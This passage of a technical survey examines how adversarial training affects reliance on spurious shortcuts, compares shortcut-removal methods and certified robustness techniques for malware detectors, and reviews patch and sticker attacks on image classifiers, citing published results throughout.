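Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 real image classifiers. These were two sizes of a standard network (ResNet18 and ResNet50), adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ attacks, each at five strengths. The shortcut was the background, which often predicts the object in a photograph.

One test pasted objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds taken either from other pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against $L_2$ attacks and five of the ten trained against $L_\infty$ attacks had a larger drop than the ordinarily trained network. A ResNet50 trained against the strongest $L_2$ attack lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

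A second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Bird and background match in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers kept each network's learned features and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. All ten $L_2$ networks and six of the ten $L_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between pictures with matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

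Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings. Networks trained against stronger $L_2$ attacks were less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. $L_\infty$ training had the same effect on a dataset with ten broad classes but not on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, a small change to a background is enough to make that background point to a wrong class, so the shortcut's scale is effectively smaller.

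The $L_2$ results are consistent across tests, and six other network designs gave similar results. The $L_\infty$ results are much weaker, since five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would give. In some of the other networks, $L_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain.

The loss of clean accuracy complicates this result. The ResNet50 with the 18.9% loss labelled only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, down from 75.8%. Perhaps any network that recognises objects less well depends more on backgrounds. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing accuracy drops on two other datasets. On pictures with noise or blur, which damage object and background equally, accuracy stayed at a roughly constant proportion of ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, the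 proportion was lower for adversarially trained networks. This supports their explanation, but an ordinarily trained network with equally low accuracy would have been a better control. The least accurate ordinarily trained network in the study still got 64.3% right.

### Shortcuts that make an attack harder

Relying on a shortcut can improve robust accuracy if the shortcut stays intact and the attacker can't easily change it. Moayeri and colleagues demonstrated this by tinting the CIFAR-10 photographs. They tinted most pictures from the first five classes red and most from the other five green, and reversed the colours for a minority. They then trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked test pictures that had the same mixture of tints.

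The networks did better under attack when the tint was more reliable. Between the least and most reliable tints, the difference in accuracy under attack was up to four times the difference in accuracy on unaltered pictures. A version with lighter and darker pictures gave a similar result, as did a test with realistic backgrounds. In that test, when backgrounds matched the class, nearly all networks gained more accuracy under attack than on unaltered pictures.

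The size of the tint probably explains much of this. The tint raised one colour channel by about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, while Mądry and colleagues allowed their attacker to change each value by at most 8. An attack that small can obscure the finer differences between a cat and a dog, but it can't turn a red picture green, so the tint still rules out half of the wrong classes. As Moayeri and colleagues say, the example is contrived, but it is enough to refute the general claim that relying on spurious correlations makes a classifier easier to attack.

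A defender who measures only robust accuracy could therefore prefer the network that depends more on the shortcut. If the tint disappeared or became associated with a different class, this network would lose its advantage and could do worse than the others.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which the trade-off found by Moayeri and colleagues does not hold. In their model, each example has a core attribute that always matches the label and a spurious attribute that matches it only part of the time. They varied how often the spurious attribute matches the label and how easily a classifier can separate the two values of each attribute.

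Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with the classifier. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier on clean data, attacked each example once and trained a second classifier on the altered examples. They compared the two classifiers on data without the spurious correlation.

Both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks made the second classifier less accurate when the correlation was strong and the shortcut was easier to separate than the core feature. But $L_\infty$ attacks made it more accurate when the correlation was moderate, over a wide range of other settings, and when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

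One reason is the shrinking rule from the two-feature example, in which an $L_\infty$ attack subtracts the same amount from every class mean, so the weaker feature loses proportionally more. If the core feature had a mean of 2 and the shortcut a mean of 1, a shift of 1 to each would leave weights of 1:0 and remove the shortcut. A moderate correlation may have a similar effect because it lowers the shortcut's average. A shortcut with a mean of 2 that matches the label only 70% of the time averages $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$, below the core feature's mean of 1 in the original example.

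Standard adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave matching results. However, all the experiments used a linear classifier on synthetic data with two features. The theoretical results are for an attack of only 0.01 on features with means between 0.5 and 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable features are in real data. Their favourable case may also be the one where a defender needs least help, because shortcuts usually cause trouble when they are easier to learn than the core feature.

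### What the hardened antivirus model relies on

The attackers in these image and synthetic experiments could change both core and spurious features. AutoRobust's agent could make only edits that keep malware working, so it comes closer to the conditions under which training should remove shortcuts. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that the method automatically identifies and removes spurious correlations, and support this with an analysis of the model's explanations.

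The researchers collected these explanations, which are small sets of report entries sufficient to produce the same label, in all 15 rounds of hardening and counted the entries from each category. In the two-class model, files dominated at first and then declined, while registry keys and system functions became more common and stayed important. Executed commands also rose steadily, which surprised the researchers. In the hardened multiclass model, system functions were the most common, which the researchers had expected because this is the only category whose entries the agent can't replace.

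The decline of files and the rise of system functions fit the argument for removal. Registry keys and commands fit it less well. The agent may replace them just as it may replace file names, so they should have declined too if training simply moved weight from replaceable to irreplaceable evidence. The agents may have concentrated on file names, or some keys and commands may be hard to disguise in practice, but the published analysis doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

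The counts are also a rough measure of what the detector uses. The explanation method doesn't score entries by importance, so a file name that is sufficient by itself counts as much as one of ten system functions that are sufficient only together. The figures are percentages, so a fall in one category raises the others even if the detector uses them no more than before. Because the researchers collected the explanations during the attacks, part of the change may come from the edited reports.

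Even a perfect measure of which categories matter would not distinguish core features from shortcuts. For example, if the system functions only identify the three malware families, the functions' growing importance means that hardening replaced one shortcut with another that this attacker can't change.

The held-out reports in the study come from the same collection as the training data, so any shortcut that works in training probably works on them too. A direct test would use data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One experiment would add an invented file name and an invented system function to 95% of malicious and 5% of harmless reports, harden the detector, and test it with these proportions reversed. If the argument for removal is right, the hardened detector should ignore the file name but still be misled by the system function.

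Newer malware is a less controlled test, because many things change at once. In *REPLICANT*, hardening raised the Android detectors' three-year scores only slightly.

### Methods that target the shortcut directly

Some training methods are meant to remove shortcuts whether or not an attacker could exploit them. They differ mainly in what the defender has to know.

**Counterfactual data augmentation** adds copies of training examples with the shortcut changed and the label kept. The defender chooses the edits in advance instead of searching for edits that raise the loss, as in adversarial training. In the two-feature example, the defender could copy every program and give each copy the shortcut value of a program from the opposite class. High values would then be equally common in both classes, so ordinary training would ignore the shortcut and reach 84.1% accuracy. Random values would not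 be enough, because half of the copies would get a value from their own class and the shortcut would still match the label in 75% of the enlarged dataset.

The defender has to know what the shortcut is and how to edit it without changing the label. Shortcuts that nobody has noticed remain, such as the archive headers that Aghakhani and colleagues' classifier used after they balanced the packers.

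**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) works with real examples and needs no edits. The defender divides the training data into groups, each combining a label with a value of the shortcut, such as water birds on land. Training then minimises the loss on whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This resembles the min-max objective, except that the maximum runs over groups and not over changes to an input. Suppose the two-feature data include a small group with the shortcut reversed, and the detector uses the score $c+ks$. For malicious programs, the score averages $1+2k$ in the large group and $1-2k$ in the small one. Any positive $k$ hurts the small group and any negative $k$ hurts the large one, so the best worst-group accuracy is 84.1%,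 at $k=0$. The defender has to know the value of the shortcut for every training example and must have some examples that break the correlation.

**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) does not require anyone to identify the shortcut. The training data have to come from several known environments, such as different hospitals or years, in which the strength of the correlation varies. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the objective as

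$$\min_{\beta,\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\beta\cdot\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\bar\beta}R^e(\bar\beta\cdot\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Here $\Phi$ is a learned representation of the input (not the normal distribution function used above), $\beta$ is the classifier that works on it, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The condition requires a single classifier to be best in every environment. Suppose the shortcut has a mean of 2 in last year's data and 1 in this year's. The best ratio of core weight to shortcut weight is 1:2 last year and 1:1 this year, so no detector that uses both features is best in both years. If the representation keeps only the core feature, the same detector is best in both years. But if the shortcut has a mean of 2 in both years, the condition does not exclude it.

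The exact condition is hard to optimise, so in practice IRM adds a penalty based on the gradient of the loss in each environment. Xin and colleagues cite a proof by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski that this version can still rely on features of the environment if there are too few environments. They also cite a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor its variants outperformed ordinary training overall.

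| Method | What the defender has to supply | When the shortcut can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with permitted edits | A list of changes that keep the label | The list omits the shortcut or limits how far it can change |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | The shortcut and a way to edit it | Nobody has noticed it |
| Group DRO | The shortcut's value for each example | No training examples break the correlation |
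| IRM | Several labelled environments | The correlation is the same in all of them |

### Adversarial training by environment

Xin and colleagues compared these approaches, except counterfactual augmentation, on image benchmarks. They also proposed domain-wise adversarial training, in which the attack applies one change to every picture from the same environment. A shared change can't be adapted to the object in each picture, so it should mostly affect what the pictures have in common, such as green grass. This roughly restricts the attacker to the shortcut without anyone having to identify it.

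In two of the benchmarks, coloured digits and NICO, the relationship between shortcut and label changes in the test data. The shortcut is colour in the digits and the setting of the photograph in NICO. In the other two benchmarks, the test data mostly contain styles (PACS) or places (Terra Incognita) that were absent from training. For malware, the first kind of change would be a packer that was used on harmless programs in the training data and on malicious ones in the test data, and the second would be a new packer.

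| Training method | Coloured digits | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, separate change for each picture | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one change for all pictures | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, one change per environment | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| Group DRO | 61.2% | 71.0% | 80.4% | 36.8% |
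| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |

Standard adversarial training, with a separate change for each picture, did slightly worse than ordinary training on both benchmarks where the correlation changed. Restricting the attack to one change per environment raised accuracy on the digits by almost ten percentage points, bringing it close to IRM's. This supports the idea that adversarial training removes a shortcut when the attack acts mainly on it.

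The evidence from real photographs is much weaker. The half-point lead over ordinary training on NICO is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 1.7 points. Separately, Xin and colleagues trained on objects with backgrounds from the same class and tested on random backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%, a gain of about 29 of the 4,185 test pictures, which could be chance. Group DRO's modest results may be partly due to the benchmark, which divides the data into environments. If Group DRO used those environments as its groups, the examples that break the correlation were never a separate group.

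Group DRO remains a standard baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes it in tests on six image and text datasets, with worst-group accuracy as the main measure. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation can still have high average accuracy, because the groups where the correlation fails are often small.

Some recent work removes those groups from the training data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes that in extreme cases certain groups may be absent. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) builds its benchmarks this way, so its Waterbirds training set shows land birds only on land and water birds only on water. The background then predicts the label perfectly, and group DRO has no group it can use to correct the error. IRM has the same problem if the correlation is perfect in every environment.

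Security data can have this gap too, for instance if the harmless programs were all packed with one set of packers and the malicious ones with another. Whether the packer or the program's behaviour determines the label can't be determined from the collected programs alone, so someone has to supply that knowledge. A defender who knows that repacking a program leaves its label unchanged can create the missing examples, either by repacking programs before training or by using an attack that repacks them during training.

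## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness

Nearly every robustness figure so far comes from running an attack. When an attack fails, the classifier may withstand every permitted change, or the search may have missed one that works. A proof covers every change in the capability set, including those nobody has thought to try.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, report both kinds of evidence for the same detectors. Estimated robust accuracy is the share of malicious files on which a particular attack failed. Verified robust accuracy is the share for which a calculation proves that no permitted change flips the label. For the same set of changes,

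$$\text{verified}\ \le\ \text{true}\ \le\ \text{estimated}$$

One of their adversarially trained detectors had an estimated robust accuracy of 84.6% against an attacker who inserts content into one branch of a PDF, but a verified robust accuracy of 0%. The true value could be anywhere in between, because a proof can fail even for a robust input if the calculation is too coarse. The attack used for the estimate was evidently weak, because estimated robust accuracy rose to 94.7% when the attacker could insert content into every branch, and the extra options should have made the attack at least as successful. The p-robustness theorem has the same problem, since a measured success rate bounds the true rate on only one side.

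### Defences that later attacks broke

Repeated failures of defences led many researchers to look for proofs of robustness. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that Athalye and colleagues (2018) used new attacks to break six of the nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, months before it took place. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) later broke thirteen more.

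A defence can look strong because it disables the attack used to test it. Suppose a detector rounds its probability to the nearest tenth. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started and the attack success rate drops. The detector is as easy to fool as before, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can use the gradient of the unrounded probability. Testing a defence with an attack designed after studying it is called adaptive evaluation.

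Chen and colleagues tested a detector whose score never falls when features are added. They used an improved version of EvadeML, an attack that edits working PDFs and checks them in a sandbox. The attack learned to lower the score with deletions, but it sometimes deleted the malicious script too, and it had little success. After they added one new edit, which moves the script elsewhere in the document, every test file got past the detector with changes to at most ten features.

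From such cases, and from those in earlier sections, four requirements for a sound test follow:

- The attacker must train or search against the final detector, because tactics learned on an earlier version can make it look too robust.
- The attacker must know the defence, including any preprocessing, and whoever runs the test must adapt the attack to it.
- The attacked files must be new to both the detector and the attacker. Otherwise the detector may just remember them.
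- The report of the test must state the budget in edits, queries and computing time, and ideally show whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

### Monotone classifiers

Incer and colleagues (2018) designed a detector for attackers who can add features but not remove them. Its score is monotone, meaning it can't fall when a feature's value increases.

The proof that additions can't hide malware from such a detector is short. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, write $P\preceq P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. Suppose that none of the attacker's changes lowers any feature in $\varphi(P)$, and that the score $f$ is monotone. Then

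$$P\preceq P'\ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(P)\le\varphi(P')\ \Rightarrow\ f(\varphi(P))\le f(\varphi(P'))$$

If the original program scores above the threshold for "malicious", the altered program does too. The proof holds however many additions the attacker makes and whatever the attacker knows. It also covers side effects, such as the location permission in the earlier Android example, as long as they are additions too.

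The same example shows the drawback of a monotone detector, which can't count anything in a program's favour. The malicious app scored 3, and its author could lower that to 0.3 by adding a settings screen and a map. Without the two negative weights, those additions raise the score to 3.8. But the score of a harmless app that sends text messages and has a settings screen, a map and location permission also rises, from −0.7 to 2.8, which is almost as high as the malicious app's original score.

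Chen and colleagues report that monotonicity lowered the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' detector by 13%, to 62% on programs newer than its training data. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much monotonicity reduced the performance of several Android detectors on the Google Play collection that *REPLICANT* also used. They updated each detector every month and tested it over 30 months. The attack success rates in the table are for APG, the greedy attack that has full knowledge of the model and could insert up to 100 pieces of code.

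| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Set-based network (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The set-based network loses the least performance. It turns the text of each feature into a vector and keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features. An added feature can raise these maxima but can't lower them, so only the last layer needs non-negative weights, whereas an ordinary network needs them in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only DeepDrebin's last layer, F1 fell to 17.5 and APG still succeeded every time.

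Reading the feature's text also lets the network use features that did not exist during training, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period were new. Having more features also helps a monotone detector tell malware from harmless apps. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, its score must be at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector used the standard 10,000 features, and 3% when it used all of them.

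The value of the monotone version depends on how often attacks occur. With no attacks, its F1 is almost ten points lower than the ordinary set-based network's. When an attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates, its F1 stayed at 38.4, while the best ordinary detector scored 36.7.

### When additions lower a feature, and when attackers remove one

The proof fails if an addition can lower a feature. Some detectors use each byte value's share of a file, and adding other bytes lowers that share. Gimenez and colleagues tested this on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs that includes such shares. They ran eight automated attacks, each for at most 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files. An ordinary neural network withstood all eight attacks on 82.0% of the files, while a monotone network did so on only 71.5%.

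They also chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly lower, such as the number of sections in a file. With these features, no attack succeeded against either network. The monotone network's robustness is proved, but for the ordinary network the result shows only that eight short attacks failed. Securing the proof lowered the AUC by about 21 points, from 89.9% for the ordinary network to 69.0% for the monotone one.

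A learned preprocessing step can make up for some unsuitable features. For example, if the attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT method learns such sums from examples of attacks and feeds them into a monotone network. On EMBER, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. The guarantee holds only if the training examples include every way in which the attacker can shift the features, so in practice ERDALT depends on known attacks much as adversarial training does. Adversarially trained decision trees withstood about 95% of the attacks and had a higher AUC, 97.6%.

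Monotonicity's more serious limit is that it gives no protection against an attacker who can delete or disguise a telltale feature, as the PDF attack that moved the script did. With monotone detectors, Chen and colleagues could verify robustness to deletions within one branch of the document for only 6% to 9% of malicious files. Herzog and colleagues leave the removal of malicious features as an open problem.

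### Verified training against insertions and deletions

Chen and colleagues wanted guarantees for both insertions and deletions. Their detectors use Hidost's features, which are the paths in a PDF's tree of objects. They measure the distance between two PDFs by counting the branches directly under the root that differ, whatever their size. Their data had 42 branches at that level.

An insertion at distance 1 can put any content into any one branch, and a deletion at distance 1 can remove any part of one. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 features, so an attacker could in theory choose among $2^{1195}$ combinations within it. Many of the resulting files would be broken or harmless, but including them keeps the set of files considered simple enough for a proof.

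Nobody can check that many combinations one by one. Chen and colleagues instead give each feature that the attacker can change a range from 0 to 1 and calculate how far the detector's score could move. Suppose two units in the network, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal the same changeable feature $x$, and the score is

$$1+2h_1-2.5h_2$$

with anything above zero counted as malicious. If the calculation treats the units as independent, the lowest score is $1-2.5=-1.5$ and the proof fails. Symbolic interval analysis, the method used here, keeps track of the fact that both units depend on $x$. The score then simplifies to $1-0.5x$, which is never below 0.5, so the proof succeeds. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which the method replaces with straight-line bounds, so it still overestimates the range somewhat.

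The lowest possible score gives an upper bound $\overline{L}$ on the worst-case loss. An attack such as PGD approaches that loss from below:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{attack}},y)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde x\in D(x)}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\ \le\ \overline{L}(\theta,x,y)$$

where $D(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the file. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. Verified training minimises the right-hand side, added here to the ordinary loss on the unaltered file. Chen and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PDFs. The last three columns of the table give verified robust accuracy on malicious test files.

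| Training | False positives | Training time | Deletion, one branch | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | Under 1 minute | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one branch | 0.15% | 7 minutes | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone (100 trees) | 1.78% | 1 minute | 7.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Verified, one branch | 0.56% | 84 minutes | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
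| Verified, one branch plus insertion in all | 1.89% | 84 minutes | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Verified training gave strong guarantees in both directions with little loss of overall accuracy, which stayed above 99%. The increase in false alarms matters more than that loss. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless test files, or about 15 of 2,698, compared with two after ordinary training. That rate is 56 times what Bošanský and colleagues consider acceptable for an antivirus product.

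Chen and colleagues then attacked the detectors with changes that the guarantees don't cover. The improved version of EvadeML, which could edit any number of branches, eventually got every file past the detector with one-branch guarantees. It had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary detector and 252 for the adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes evasion harder for the attacker. It does require more edits, but Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Sec-SVM showed how little extra edits may matter when a program makes them automatically.

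The detector with the additional guarantee for insertions in all branches did better, and an attack adapted to it still failed on 44% of the files after three weeks. The guarantees apply only to edits of malicious files, so they don't cover an attacker who starts from a harmless PDF and puts a malicious script into it. The detector with one-branch guarantees caught none of the 250 files made this way, and the one with the additional guarantee caught 50.8%. The monotone detector caught 48.8%, only five fewer files.

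### Certificates from a vote

Randomised smoothing provides a robustness guarantee without examining the classifier's internals. It makes many randomly damaged copies of an input, classifies each one and takes a vote. If an attacker can alter only a small part of the input, most of the damaged copies may not contain the alteration.

Huang and colleagues applied this to MalConv, a neural network that reads the bytes of a Windows program. Their method deletes each byte with probability $p$. Let $\mu$ be the share of copies of the original file that the network labels malicious, and suppose the attacker replaces $r$ bytes. All $r$ of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and the copy is then the same as one made from the original file. At worst, every other copy votes "harmless". The share of "malicious" votes for the altered file is therefore at least

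$$\mu-(1-p^r)$$

The verdict stands as long as this is at least one half, which gives the largest number of bytes that the certificate can cover:

$$r\ \le\ \frac{\log(3/2-\mu)}{\log p}$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. Nobody can calculate $\mu$ exactly, so they estimate it from about a thousand copies and allow for sampling error. The certificate then holds with high probability.

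With $p=0.995$, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 138 bytes. The measured median was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of a file. The table shows how the choice of $p$ affects accuracy on two datasets.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
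| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A detector can still be right 96.5% of the time with 99.5% of a program's bytes deleted, but the certified changes are tiny compared with those made in real attacks. To certify 10,000 inserted bytes, the method would have to delete at least 99.993% of the file, leaving at most about 69 bytes of a one-megabyte program. Requiring fewer votes for "malicious" raised the median certified change for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without affecting accuracy.

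Smoothing also gave some protection beyond the certificate. Four of six published attacks, most of which changed far more bytes than the certificate allows, had their lowest success rate against the smoothed detector. The success rate of an attack that moves blocks of code fell by 20 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues' adversarial training did much better against such an attack, though in a different experiment.

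Another version of the method divides the file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and takes the majority verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 chunks are classified as malicious and the attacker can overwrite one continuous stretch that touches at most ten. At least 60 chunks will still be classified as malicious, so the verdict can't change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports such guarantees for three byte-reading networks, against both overwritten stretches and inserted content. Huang and colleagues object to a similar method because many published attacks alter more than a single stretch.

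A more recent certificate for malware is not valid. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, set 20% of the feature groups to zero, add normally distributed noise to 10% of the remaining features and take a vote over 50 copies altered this way. They then calculate the certified distance with a formula that applies when every feature receives such noise, but any given feature reaches their classifier unchanged in about 72% of copies.

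Suppose the classifier labels a file malicious when one feature is below 5, and the file's value is 4.999. About 96% of copies vote "malicious". With noise of 0.3 and an allowance for sampling error, the formula then certifies changes of up to about 0.2, but a change of only 0.002 takes the value past 5 and flips 72% of the votes. The experiments also give little evidence that the method helps, because the unprotected detector already caught 99.80% of the altered malware and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. Giri and colleagues report larger differences, but these come from random noise, which is a poor substitute for an attack.

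*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the share of deleted elements to each input. On text, this increased the median number of sequences that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit that a certificate allows multiplies the number of sequences it covers. In the earlier malware study, 128 edits around a 10-kilobyte file covered more than $10^{606}$ files, or nearly five orders of magnitude per edit. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude would be about six more edits.

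### Guarantees compared with adversarial training

| Method | Changes covered | Cost on ordinary files | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Any that the defender can generate, without proof | 0.15% false positives on PDFs, up from 0.07% | 7 minutes for PDFs, up to ten days per pass for Windows programs |
| Monotone classifier | Any number of additions | 20% to 65% of F1 on Android, 1.8% false positives on PDFs | About a minute for PDFs |
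| Verified training | Insertions and deletions in a set number of branches | 0.6% to 1.9% false positives on PDFs | 84 minutes for PDFs |
| Deletion smoothing | Any edits up to a few hundred bytes | 2 to 15 points of accuracy | About a thousand classifications for each file checked |

Only the PDF figures come from the same data and computer. The effect of adversarial training on false positives also varies more than the table shows. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts that raised false positives to 67% and 85%. They attribute such failures to training on altered malware with no limit on how closely it may resemble harmless files.

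Adversarial training is the most flexible of the four, since it can use any attack a defender can run, including ones that rewrite code. The monotone classifier adds almost no computation and has the most useful guarantee for malware, because the guarantee holds for changes of any size. A defender who can't accept its loss of accuracy could run it beside an ordinary detector and flag a file if either one does. Additions could then hide only malware that the monotone detector already misses, but users would get false alarms from both.

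## Physical attacks on images and human attacks on text classifiers

An attacker who alters malware has to keep it working, but attacks on image and text classifiers have different constraints. In a physical attack on an image classifier, the attacker can change a real object but not the digital image, and the change should not make bystanders suspicious. An attacker trying to get text past a filter can write anything, as long as people would still agree that it contains what the filter should catch.

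### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, studied three attacks that other researchers had developed for real objects. One uses patterned eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition, another uses stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign, and the third uses a printed patch that can go on any object. Wu and colleagues simulated all three on digital images and left out practical problems such as printing and viewing angle.

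They first tested PGD adversarial training against the eyeglass frames, using a network that recognised ten people. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture. The most robust version had trained on changes of up to 8 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. It got fewer than 70% of the faces right without an attack, compared with 98.9% after ordinary training, and fewer than 40% under a strong attack. Randomised smoothing, which here adds random noise to the pixels, got fewer than 20% right even under fairly weak attacks.

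One possible explanation is that resisting small changes to every pixel is too hard to learn. Another is that learning it is the wrong preparation for attacks with eyeglass frames. Wu and colleagues favour the second, because PGD training did work against PGD attacks. A face network trained with a per-pixel limit raised in steps to 16 got 73.6% right when PGD could change each pixel by up to 8, while the ordinary network got none right.

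Changing 6.5% of the pixels by 128 averages 8.3 per pixel over the whole picture, about the same as changing every pixel by 8. But PGD training with a limit of 8 covers only attacks that change no pixel by more than 8, so the frames lie far outside its capability set. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because training with a limit of 16 from the start made no progress, and a limit high enough to include stickers would let the attacker repaint the whole picture.

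### Training with rectangles

Wu and colleagues instead trained against an attacker who can place one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the picture and make large changes inside it. The best attack would run PGD at every position, which takes too long. Their attack slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, keeps the position with the highest loss, and runs PGD only there. On a face photograph, this still means checking up to 1,936 positions. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and checks only those. With either version, they then train the classifier on the attacked images, as in ordinary adversarial training.

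The table shows accuracy on traffic signs. The training rectangle covered about 5% of the picture, and the sticker attack ran for 1,000 steps.

| Training | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| PGD, limit raised in steps to 16 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, fast search | 95.8% | 100% | 84.0% |
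| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

Rectangle training did much better than the older methods, but the most robust version lost six percentage points on ordinary signs. One reason may be that a rectangle can hide the part of a sign that determines its label, such as the number on a speed limit sign. The sticker test used only 40 stop signs, so small differences between methods mean little.

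Rectangle training also defended face recognition against the eyeglass frames far better than PGD training or smoothing did, although the frames aren't rectangular. The next table shows accuracy against the printed patch, by the share of the picture the patch covered. The face network was trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture.

| Data | Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
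|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces | PGD | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Faces | Rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Traffic signs | PGD | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Traffic signs | Rectangles | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

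The face network was more vulnerable to small patches after PGD training than with no hardening. Rectangle training still worked against patches one and a half times as large as the training rectangle, but accuracy on faces fell drastically once the patch covered a quarter of the picture.

These results support what Tong, Vorobeychik and others found with conserved features in PDFs, that a training attack has to make the same general kind of change as a real one but doesn't have to imitate it in detail. A grey box filled with computed noise is not a realistic object, but like the real attacks, it makes a large change confined to a small area.

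### Later tests of patch training

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) used an attack that changed both the patch's position and its contents. They kept the patch away from the centre of the picture so it could not hide the object, and they trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. Clean accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks misclassified 8.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 9.7% for a network trained normally. Either precaution could explain why they avoided the loss of clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues saw on traffic signs.

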